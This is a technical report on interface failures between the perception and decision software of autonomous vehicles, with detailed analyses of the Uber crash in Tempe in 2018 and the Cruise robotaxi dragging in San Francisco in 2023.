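# Interface failures between perception and decision modules in deployed autonomous systems

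## What are the perception and decision parts of an autonomous system, and what is an interface failure?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its own movements without moment-to-moment human control. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery drones, planetary landers and warehouse robots. Engineers usually build the software as a chain of modules, each with its own inputs, outputs and tests. The perception modules come first and turn raw sensor readings into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed. The decision modules come later and determine what the machine does. The main one is the planner, which picks a path and a speed. In road vehicles, the hardware and software together are called an automated driving system (ADS).

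An interface is the point where one module passes data to the next. The term covers both the data and the assumptions that designers on each side made about it, such as what a value means, how old it may be, and how far to rely on it. An interface failure is an unsafe action that results from what one module passed on, or from how the next one used it, even though no component broke down. For example, a car may hit a cyclist even though perception detected the cyclist, the planner followed its rules, and the brakes worked.

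### One cyclist, from sensor to brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). A cyclist is 45 metres ahead and 9 metres to the right of the car's path, riding towards that path at 3 metres per second. In three seconds both will be at the same spot. This example is invented, but anyone can inspect software that would handle it in open-source driving systems such as Autoware. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes the system's perception side step by step.

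The chain can start with a lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. It outputs a cloud of points, not yet grouped into objects. A detector, by default a neural network, finds objects in the cloud and gives each one a pose (its position and heading), a shape and a class. Autoware's modules exchange data through the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework for robot software. ROS's *ObjectClassification* message contains a code number for the class and a probability between 0 and 1. There are twelve codes, including ones for car, bicycle, pedestrian, animal and unknown.

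The detector discards low-scoring objects, so some of its uncertainty never reaches the next module. Autoware's basic lidar network keeps only objects that score at least 0.35, while a camera-only detector in the same system keeps those that score at least 0.2. If the lidar network gives a cyclist a score of 0.34, the next module receives no detection of the cyclist from that network, not even an uncertain one.

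The detector's output also has no velocity yet, because a single frame contains no motion. Under the definition of ROS's *Object* message, a receiver may rely on the pose and shape of an object that has only been detected, but on its velocity and acceleration only after tracking. The tracker matches detections across frames, gives each object an identity number and estimates its speed. It needs some history to do this well. At ten frames a second the cyclist moves 30 centimetres between frames, and if each measured position is off by 10 centimetres, a speed computed from two frames can be wrong by 2 metres per second. A track that has just begun, or has just restarted without its earlier history, is therefore a poor guide to where the cyclist is heading.

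Autoware's tracker accepts up to twelve detection channels, and a settings file specifies how far to rely on each. One simple detector, which clusters lidar points, is allowed to start a new track, but the tracker ignores its estimates of size and orientation. Similarly, a flag in ROS's *TrackedObjectKinematics* indicates whether an object's orientation is unavailable, fully available, or correct only up to a sign flip. The last option suits a car that shows up as a long box of points, because its axis is clear but the choice of which end to call the front is arbitrary. Both interfaces have their assumptions in writing, which helps only if the receiving module reads them.

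The object message also has a timestamp because the age of the data matters. If the data are 0.2 seconds old, the car in the example is 3 metres closer to the cyclist than they indicate. Autoware's tracker publishes ten times a second and projects every track forward to the moment of publication. An earlier design waited for the slower of two detectors and produced nothing for a frame if one input was missing. The present tracker continues with an extrapolated position instead. This makes the output steadier, but the next module receives a position in every update whether or not a sensor has just confirmed it.

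The prediction module then estimates where each tracked object will go. Autoware's default version uses the lanes on a detailed map. For the cyclist, it might predict a path straight across the road, or one that turns and follows the traffic. The planner receives the objects with these paths attached. In Autoware, it also receives the traffic signals, a grid that marks blind spots, and the raw obstacle points, so an object that no detector could classify may still appear as an obstacle.

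The planner then chooses a speed. Stopping from speed *v* at a steady deceleration *a* takes *v*²/2*a*, which for 15 metres per second and a firm 4 metres per second squared is about 28 metres. The car can travel another 17 metres, for a little over a second, before it must brake to stop short of the cyclist's path. Control software turns the chosen speeds into brake commands. But suppose the planner's input lists the cyclist's velocity as zero, which makes the cyclist a stationary object 9 metres to the side. The position is correct in every update, but nothing in the input calls for braking until the cyclist is almost in the way. By the time the cyclist comes within a metre of the car's line, the car is 5 metres from the crossing point.

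Engineers disagree about whether prediction belongs to perception or to decision. Autoware treats it as part of perception. Apollo, the open driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu, makes it a separate stage. Apollo's *Class Architecture and Overview* describes a message that combines each perceived obstacle with a predicted trajectory for the planner. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), an account of the robotaxi company's current design, groups prediction with planning, since a single decoder both predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own trajectories. The components in Waymo's design exchange ordinary objects and road features, but also learned embeddings, which are long lists of numbers whose meaning took shape in training, so an engineer can no longer read everything that passes between them.

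Apollo's convention, which treats prediction as a separate stage with a handover on each side, is the most useful for studying accidents. Merging prediction with the stage before or after it would hide one of the two handovers where a correct detection can turn into a wrong expectation.

### Broken parts, limited designs and bad handovers

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued that the traditional search for a broken part misses a large and growing class of accidents. She distinguishes component failure accidents, in which one or more parts break, sometimes in a cascade, from component interaction accidents, which arise among parts that all meet their individual requirements. In this scheme, a component fails only when it does not perform the function its requirements define. If a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front, the brakes have not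 failed. Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software shut down the descent engines after registering normal noise from the unfolding legs as a touchdown.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives a more everyday example. A car rental company in Washington state had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. Customers drove the cars onto ferries and switched off their engines. When the ferries moved, the devices worked as their designers intended and disabled the cars, which halted the ferry service until tow trucks had cleared the decks.

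Software makes such cases more common, because it does not wear out or stop at random. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the typical software-related loss as one in which code does exactly what its developers intended, in a setting where that behaviour is unsafe. In the paper's account, a controller chooses its actions using a process model, its internal representation of the current situation. If the feedback that updates the model is incorrect, missing or delayed, the controller can act sensibly on a situation that does not exist. In a car, the planner is the controller, and the list of tracked and predicted objects is a large part of its process model.

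The car industry uses the term "functional insufficiency" for hazards that involve no fault. The international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines it as either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the designers asked for, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor. Either may have no effect until some condition on the road triggers it.

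Invented cases make the differences plainer:

- **Broken component.** The motor that spins a lidar seizes on a cold morning. The point cloud stops, and the car runs into a parked van.
- **Functional insufficiency.** Someone carries a large mirror across the road. The laser pulses bounce away from the car, and the detector outputs an empty road. Every part meets its specification, which nobody wrote with mirrors in mind.
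- **Interface failure.** A tracker reports a car standing in a driveway and correctly flags its orientation as uncertain up to a sign flip. The prediction module reads the orientation and ignores the flag. It predicts that the car will drive forwards towards the garage. The car drives out into the road, and the planner has not slowed down.

The categories overlap. ISO's definition is broad enough to cover most interface failures, and the standard uses the term "multiple-point functional insufficiency" for a weakness in one element that leads to hazardous behaviour only when combined with weaknesses in others. ISO also concedes that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults. It seems best to treat interface failure as a narrower label, for cases where the harm depends on the handover. The driveway accident fits this label because it would not happen if the prediction module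 read one more field, whereas the mirror leaves nothing in the lidar data for a later module to use.

Whether the unread flag is a bug in the prediction module, and so a component failure, depends on the module's requirements. If they required its programmers to use the flag, the module failed in Leveson's sense. If they did not cover the flag, the module did its job and the mistake lies in the design of the whole system. Machine learning makes the question harder because a developer can seldom write down exactly which cyclists a neural network must detect, and a module can't fail in this sense without a requirement. Outsiders also rarely see the requirements.

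### Choosing cases and grading the evidence

This report counts an accident as an interface failure if no component was reported broken and the unsafe action can be traced to what one module passed on or how another used it. The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is one such case. The US National Transportation Safety Board reports in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that Uber's test car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but disregarded her tracking history whenever it reclassified her.

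The absence of a reported component failure does not show that every component worked. At Tempe, the evidence that no component was broken is partly that the ADS reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, but a system can report only the faults it was designed to detect. Developers almost never publish test records for single modules, so the claim that each module had passed its tests is usually an inference and may be wrong in any particular case. Even when an action can be traced to an interface, investigators may name a different official cause. The NTSB gave the probable cause at Tempe as the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors.

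How reliable a reconstruction is depends on who had access to the data. The best evidence comes from an independent investigation with recorded data. At Tempe, investigators used a comprehensive dataset from Uber to build a timeline of classifications and predicted paths, in places down to a tenth of a second. They also found that the car's recorded motion was consistent with data from Volvo's factory-installed modules. No separate system recorded the classifications, so even this grade of evidence depends partly on what the developer's own system stored.

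A recall report by the manufacturer, or a study it commissioned, ranks one grade lower as evidence. The company knows its system better than any outsider does, but it has an interest in the conclusions. For *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) worked from two commissioned documents, a law firm's report and a technical analysis, both about a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. Both excluded safety engineering practices from their scope. The published technical analysis also has redactions, including the direction the pedestrian was moving when another car first struck her, which a study of tracking and prediction would need. Koopman still assembled a detailed timeline from the two documents. An independent author can draw better conclusions from such material, but the company still selected the underlying data.

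Press accounts of documents or interviews are the weakest grade of evidence. A journalist may obtain an internal memo that no investigator saw, but readers cannot check the memo, and the person who leaked it may have withheld another that contradicts it. The grades apply more to single claims than to whole accidents, because the timeline of a crash may come from federal investigators while the explanation of the software comes only from the manufacturer.

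## Why did Uber's test car not brake for a pedestrian it had detected?

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental automated driving system (ADS). It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with one employee in the driver's seat to supervise. The road was dry and had street lighting.

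The NTSB examined the car's brakes, lights, suspension and tyres and found no defect that could have affected its performance. The automated driving system had also reported no failures. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) from her and travelling at 44 mph. The car was still doing 39 mph when it hit her, and it had lost most of that speed because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction.

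### The last 5.6 seconds

This is a condensed version of the investigators' timeline, which appears in the final report and in NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical account of the car's automated driving system.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Stationary | None |
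| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several changes between vehicle and other | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around the object |
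| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency; one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Hold ends; alarm sounds; plan for a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator turns the steering wheel |

"Other" was the label for an object that the ADS could not identify. The label "pedestrian" never came up.

Herzberg walked from left to right throughout. The lane widths in the final report suggest that she covered roughly 30 feet in those 5.6 seconds, a brisk walk. The ADS never predicted that she would cross the road, only that she would stand still or move along a lane with the traffic. Even the emergency at 1.2 seconds rested on a wrong prediction, because the ADS put her path in the car's lane, apparently as a cyclist riding along it, when she was about to walk out of that lane on the far side.

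Radar estimated the pedestrian's speed 5.6 seconds before impact, but when lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the ADS treated her as a new object with no history or velocity. It did the same each time it changed her label. She had been in the car's sensor data for three seconds when the ADS first labeled her a bicycle, and it still predicted that she would stay where she was.

### Three design rules

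Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, meaning the places where the sensors had already detected it, and from a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally had the goal of following that lane. If the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* (Driscoll, 2019) reproduces an email in which Peter Ladkin, a safety specialist in Bielefeld, explains that because the labels kept switching, the system had no reliable trajectory and so could not apply the simple rule that a thing moving into the car's path is a danger, whatever it is.

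The lost history does not explain everything. The timeline lists only changes and has no entries between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, so the label stayed at "bicycle" for that second and the software could accumulate history again. Herzberg must have moved about a metre and a half sideways in that time, yet the predicted path still ran straight along the left lane. The goal that came with the label seems to have outweighed a second of sideways motion, although the NTSB cautions that the prediction depended on many factors besides those in its table.

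A second rule assigned no goal to objects labeled "other". The ADS treated such an object as fixed at its current position and considered it a possible obstacle only if that position was directly in the car's path. The NTSB explains that when the ADS could not identify an object, it also could not determine where the object was heading. That is a good reason to make no prediction, but this design in effect predicted that the object would stay put, which gave the planner no basis for slowing down.

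Even if Uber's software had correctly labeled Herzberg a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. She was 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk, and the software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from her observed velocity, but only while it detected her continuously and kept the label "pedestrian".

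The third rule governed hard braking. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) of more than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the ADS held back its planned braking for one second, a step known as action suppression. During that second, the software checked the hazard and calculated another path, and the operator could take over but was not alerted that the pause had begun. If the danger remained and braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, the ADS braked up to those limits. If it could not, the ADS sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

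Uber's stated reason was that an experimental system often detects hazards that do not exist, and the company did not want its cars making extreme manoeuvres in response. Ladkin thought this concern had some merit, since a car that brakes hard where a human would not is likely to be hit from behind. Uber's records give the concern some support. They list 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, though the NTSB does not say how many of those followed hard braking. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause may be technically reasonable in a system under development, but found that Uber had added to the risk by ruling out hard braking when a crash was unavoidable.

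According to the NTSB's final report, the ADS could brake quite hard, but only after a delay and only if this would prevent the crash. Accounts of the crash often say simply that Uber had disabled emergency braking, a description that goes back to the NTSB's preliminary report. Urbanism Next's summary of that report, *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, gives Uber's explanation that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control, and puts the recognition of the emergency at 1.3 seconds before impact. The final report corrected the time to 1.2 seconds. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) still describes emergency braking as disabled.

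The three rules made each other worse. A one-second pause is tolerable if the system usually recognizes real emergencies with a second to spare. But because of how it handled changed labels and unknown objects, it could recognize an emergency very late, most likely when the objects were hardest to identify. The rule against braking to soften a crash then kept the system from using the brakes to reduce the severity of a crash it could no longer avoid.

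### How late was 1.2 seconds?

The NTSB did not say when the ADS could last have stopped the car within its own limits. This report's own calculation starts from 44.6 mph (19.9 metres per second), the speed recorded 2.5 seconds before impact. It assumes that the car holds that speed until braking begins, that the brakes respond instantly, and that the car stops completely before reaching Herzberg.

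At a jerk of 5 metres per second cubed, the deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared. With initial speed *v*, jerk *j* and time *t*, the car covers *vt* − *jt*³/6 in that time, or about 26 metres, and slows to 15 metres per second. Stopping from there at a steady 7 metres per second squared takes another 16 metres. At its original speed, the car would cover the total of 42 metres in 2.1 seconds, so braking had to begin about 2.1 seconds before impact. Without the jerk limit, the car needs only 28 metres to stop, and braking could begin about 1.4 seconds before impact.

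The system recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, after both braking deadlines had passed. The planner's input did not require an emergency stop at either deadline. At 2.1 seconds, the perception module classified the pedestrian as a bicycle travelling along the next lane. At 1.4 seconds, it classified her as an unknown stationary object, which the car could steer around.

The car did not need to stop completely to avoid hitting Herzberg. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) reports that police investigators calculated she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to clear the car. At her pace, that would have taken less than half a second. Based on the speeds in the NTSB's table, the car was about 22 metres from her when the emergency began. Braking immediately at 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to below 20 mph.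 It would also have delayed the car by a little under half a second, so the car might have missed her. The jerk limit gets less attention than the one-second pause, but even without the pause, the same braking under that limit would have reduced the speed only to the low or middle thirties, because most of the 1.2 seconds would have been spent building up the deceleration.

Uber later removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. By the same arithmetic, a full stop under the new limit would have to begin about 1.6 seconds before impact, which is still earlier than 1.2 seconds. Better braking rules could have made the crash less severe or given Herzberg time to get clear, but a full stop also required an earlier and better prediction.

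### Volvo's own brakes, and two simulations

The XC90 came from the factory with City Safety, which warns the driver and brakes automatically for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Uber's cars switched it off whenever the ADS was on. Volvo and Uber gave investigators two reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent one, which was itself an interface problem.

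Ladkin did not blame Uber for this, because two safety systems that run together can interact in hazardous ways, and finding all those interactions is, in his words, "a monster task". But he thought using different radar frequencies would have been better than switching one system off. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and agreed with Volvo on which system's brake command would take priority in which circumstances. City Safety's collision warning and emergency braking have stayed on during autonomous driving since the tests resumed in December 2018.

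Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done in 20 variants of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles based on the video of the crash. City Safety would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. If the driver did not react, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variants because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

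These results come from the system's maker and rest on the favourable assumptions that the simulated sensors worked perfectly and the pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The NTSB also notes that City Safety's pedestrian braking worked only up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when the braking would have begun. Its account of the simulation does not explain how Volvo dealt with this. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, provided better evidence by repeating the crash on a closed course with the same model of car, the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. It seems fair to conclude that City Safety would probably have prevented Herzberg's death, even if the figure of 17 in 20 is not exact.

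In the other simulation, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. According to Uber, the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross in front of the car and began to brake more than 4 seconds before the impact, which prevented the crash in the simulation.

By then Uber had changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian. It had also made other changes, and its engineers knew exactly which crash the software had to handle. The simulation therefore cannot show which change produced the different result, or whether keeping the history would have been enough. The new software labeled the pedestrian correctly from 4.5 seconds before the original time of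 impact, so the old rule of discarding history when a label changed might never have mattered in that run.

### The operator and the company

Uber relied on the operator, rather than the ADS, as the final safeguard. She was supposed to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. On this trip, her phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before impact, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

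The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. It calculated that such a driver could have stopped in time by braking hard within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site, or about 2 seconds before impact. This estimate appears cautious, because the NTSB seems to have counted back 2.1 seconds from impact, the time the car needs to stop at the 0.92 g that the road surface allowed. (The match with the 2.1 seconds calculated above is a coincidence.) But the car needs only 22 metres for such a stop, and at 44.6 mph it is still 22 metres away about 1.1 seconds before impact. A human driver therefore probably had about a second more than the NTSB calculated.

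The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber contributed by not adequately assessing safety risks, overseeing its operators, or guarding against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop checking a machine that nearly always works. It traced all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transportation department's weak oversight of automated vehicle testing. The NTSB asked federal and state authorities to review such testing more closely.

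The way Uber ran its tests seems to have made the operator's lapse more likely. The company had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. In the autumn of 2017, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It had no safety division or formal safety plan, and the head of operations also served as safety manager. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode before the crash.

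*What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), a study of responsibility for the crash, records that prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. But the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, The Independent reported.

### Perception, interface or supervision?

The ADS did not need the right label to avoid Herzberg. An object the size of a person and a bicycle was moving steadily towards the car's lane, and its position and speed were reason enough to brake. Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, wondered why developers care so much about classification when, for now, only two classes matter: objects that a car must not hit, and objects such as blown snow or plastic bags that it may. This goes too far as a general rule, because a parked car and a child at the kerb call for different predictions, but it fits this crash. Some writers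 still treat Tempe as a perception failure. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) cites the changing labels in its introduction as evidence that perception systems do not always work as expected, and perception clearly did work badly here, since the ADS never applied the right label in 5.6 seconds.

Others, including the NTSB in its statement of cause, attribute the crash mainly to supervision and management. Macrae goes further, sorting its sources into five domains (structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural), only one of which concerns the technology as such. This view has merit. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber used motorised dummies to train operators for such encounters, but its software had no goal to represent this kind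 of crossing. Macrae also notes that Uber could put new software on public roads without it passing a defined set of track tests. Ladkin thought that any decent hazard identification process would have caught both the missing category of pedestrian and the loss of trajectory when labels changed.

Supervision and management explain why nobody corrected the design and why nobody stepped in that night, but not why a machine that had detected a large object in the road for more than five seconds failed to brake. The interface reading explains that best. A change of label altered which data the prediction software used, the predictions gave the planner nothing to avoid, and the braking rules assumed an early warning and an alert human. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* gives a similar account, describing a breakdown between perceiving and acting, compounded by weak oversight. The interface reading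 does not displace the NTSB's probable cause, however, because an attentive operator would probably have saved Herzberg despite all three rules.

The public record does not settle whether the tracker lost Herzberg's earlier positions or the prediction module failed to use them. The NTSB writes in its summary that the ADS continued to track her until the crash, and elsewhere that the ADS no longer considered her history when it generated a new path. On this account, the history existed and the prediction module did not use it. But the table lists the history as "unavailable" after each change of label, and the analysis describes the ADS as perceiving a new object each time. That would mean the tracker started afresh and the prediction module never received the earlier positions, which would put more of the fault in perception. In both cases the failure lay in what passed between tracking and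 prediction, but the module that needed fixing would differ. Uber has not published the requirements that would show which one was at fault.

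## Why did a Cruise robotaxi drive on with a pedestrian underneath it?

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk near Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with severe injuries.

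Cruise did not tell reporters about the dragging, or point it out to regulators in its first briefings. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later, and its chief executive left. By January 2025 Cruise had ceased business operations.

Nearly everything publicly known about what the software did comes from Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired. Cruise (2024) published Exponent's root cause analysis as an appendix to a law firm's review of the company's dealings with regulators. Seven of the analysis's nine tables have no visible title. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, by law scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024), describes Exponent as known for working with defendants and criticises redactions that hide even the number of cameras on the car.

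### Forty-seven seconds

This timeline condenses Exponent's account and Koopman's merged version of it. Times are in seconds from the robotaxi's first contact with the pedestrian.

| Time | On the road | In the robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | Pedestrian approaches the junction on foot | Detects, classifies and tracks her |
| −7.9 | She enters the far crosswalk against the signal | Accelerating, at about 5.5 mph |
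| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | Still accelerating, at about 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, facing oncoming traffic | Predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan already meet |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | Nissan carries her along | Tracking becomes intermittent |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph, no braking |
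| −0.41 | | Predicts a collision with unidentified "occupied space" |
| −0.25 | | Commands braking and steering at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph | Registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | Left front wheel runs over her | Anti-lock brakes activate |
| 1.78 | Robotaxi stops | |
| 1.83 | Robotaxi moves off and drags her | Pullover begins |
| 3.8 | Her body resists the movement | Traction control activates |
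| 5.8 | | Diagnoses a degraded state and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | Robotaxi comes to rest with a rear wheel on her legs | |

### How a side impact became a pullover

Cruise's software had a separate collision module that detected contact with the car's body, estimated how severe the collision was, and selected what the car would do next. Exponent describes two of its inputs in the unredacted text. One was the type of object. The module put motor vehicles and other large objects in one group and treated everything else as a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a vehicle. The other input was the place of impact, either the front, the rear or one of the sides.

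The collision detection module determined the place of impact from the object's tracked position just before contact. By then the lidars detected almost nothing of the woman except one raised leg, bent out towards the neighbouring lane. The detections were too patchy for an accurate track, and the position passed to collision detection was beside the car, so the module reported a side impact.

That label determined the car's response. The design called for an emergency stop after a frontal impact, which would have kept the car where it was. A side impact counted as less severe and led to an "outermost lane stop", in which the car looks for a place to stop at the edge of the road. According to the law firm's review, this search can continue for up to 100 feet or a full block.

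Unlike Uber's software at Tempe, Cruise's braked for an object it could not identify and treated it as a possible person. Exponent therefore concludes that the intermittent classification did not contribute to the restart. The collision module had the right object type but the wrong position. The published text does not show whether the tracker marked that position as unreliable, so outsiders cannot tell whether the collision module failed to use a warning or never received one.

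The car had further evidence before it moved again. Its front wheel went over the woman and set off the anti-lock brakes a second and a half before the car stopped, which fits a frontal run-over much better than a side impact. The published account does not indicate that such a signal could change the label. The morning after the crash, a Cruise director drafted a different explanation for regulators, saying that remote staff had rated the crash a "minor collision", for which a pullover was allowed. This cannot explain why the car moved again, because it did so before any of the staff could have assessed the collision.

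Even with the wrong label, the car might have stayed where it was. It was already in the outermost traffic lane, with only a bicycle lane between it and the kerb, which according to Exponent satisfied the location requirement for the manoeuvre. But the car's semantic map, which records what each part of the road is for, mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the ADS rejected its current position and went to find another.

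Exponent calls the map error a contributing factor. In its public statement, Cruise adds that it was "not a leading cause" of the pullover. That ranking is hard to defend from this crash alone, since a correct map would probably have made the wrong impact label harmless. The ranking makes more sense for crashes in general, because a car with a correct map and the same wrong label could still drag a person if it had stopped in an inner lane. A map error alone would not move a car that had correctly registered a frontal impact. Koopman argues that map errors are inevitable and that the decision to move after a collision has to withstand them.

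No module recognised the woman during the seven seconds that followed. Her feet and lower legs were visible in the left side camera from first contact to the final stop. The automated driving system briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that the training data contained no pictures of legs protruding from under the car.

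As her body resisted the car, the left rear wheel's rotation increasingly differed from that of the other wheels. After four seconds of movement, the mismatch was large enough to put the ADS into a degraded state, a category Cruise had created for malfunctions of the car itself. The car stopped because the software misclassified the effect of her body as a technical problem. The stop took three seconds. Exponent describes it as immediate, but Koopman points out that Cruise's own definitions describe a gradual slowdown.

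### What "no fault" means here

Exponent found no evidence of reported hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash. It reviewed the recorded data, inspected the car and went through 19 work orders. One was from the morning of the crash, when the right front camera needed recalibration. Technicians cleaned the sensor, and calibration tests confirmed the fix.

This is good evidence against a dead lidar, a failed brake or a crashed program. As at Tempe, it is weaker evidence against faults that the car could not report. Exponent cautions that it relied on material from Cruise and could not guarantee that this was accurate or complete. Exponent also lacked the time to evaluate every relevant part of the software's design.

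The car's map contained an error, which Exponent evidently did not count as a software fault. Almost six weeks before Exponent finished its analysis, Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) had listed the collision detection subsystem as defective in all 950 copies of the driverless software. The two documents are compatible, because software can work as designed and still be unsafe. Koopman cites the crash as a reason for safety engineers to look for functional insufficiencies as well as faults.

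The word "fault" can mislead people who do not know how narrowly engineers use it. Cruise staff already knew that the car had dragged the woman when they included the sentence "We have not identified a fault in AV response" in the talking points for their first meeting with NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

### Could the robotaxi have avoided her?

Exponent attributes the robotaxi's first contact with the pedestrian to the Nissan, which threw her into the robotaxi's path. It concludes that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that stopping in time was physically possible.

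Koopman relies on Exponent's own calculation that, allowing for the delay in the brake system, the ADS could have avoided all contact by requesting the brakes at least 0.78 seconds beforehand. The woman landed in the lane at that moment, so a car that waited for her to land would have had to request the brakes instantly to avoid her. In his shorter paper, Koopman accepts that readers may consider some delay necessary, and he connects it to the trade-off with false alarms, which had also worried Uber. But the ADS took about half a second to command the brakes, and the car slowed by only 0.5 mph before contact. A somewhat faster response would probably have reduced her injuries.

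The robotaxi looks worse if its reaction time is measured from the Nissan's impact with the pedestrian, 2.9 seconds before its own. By Exponent's figure, it could have begun braking as late as 0.78 seconds before contact and still stopped in time, which leaves about 2.1 seconds to react, ample for a computer. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that reacting to the first impact might not have helped, unless the redacted pages contain a reason. Exponent assumes that human drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so even among them, the fastest could have stopped just in time. Exponent seems to have reached its harsher conclusion by adding another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for braking and comparing the total with 2.9 seconds. This method ignores the extra time a car takes to cover the same distance while braking, and the NTSB's estimate for the driver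 at Tempe seems to contain the same error.

The ADS did not react to the Nissan's impact with the woman because its planner had no rule for using predictions that pointed to a collision between other road users. Nearly five seconds before the robotaxi hit her, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The software checked each path for conflicts with the robotaxi's planned course and found none, but it did not consider whether the Nissan would hit the woman or what might happen to them afterwards. This was a second interface failure, separate from the one that caused the dragging.

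Cruise staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", according to Koopman, who considers it quite foreseeable that a car will throw a pedestrian into another lane. A similar crash has since happened in Dallas. Police said a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

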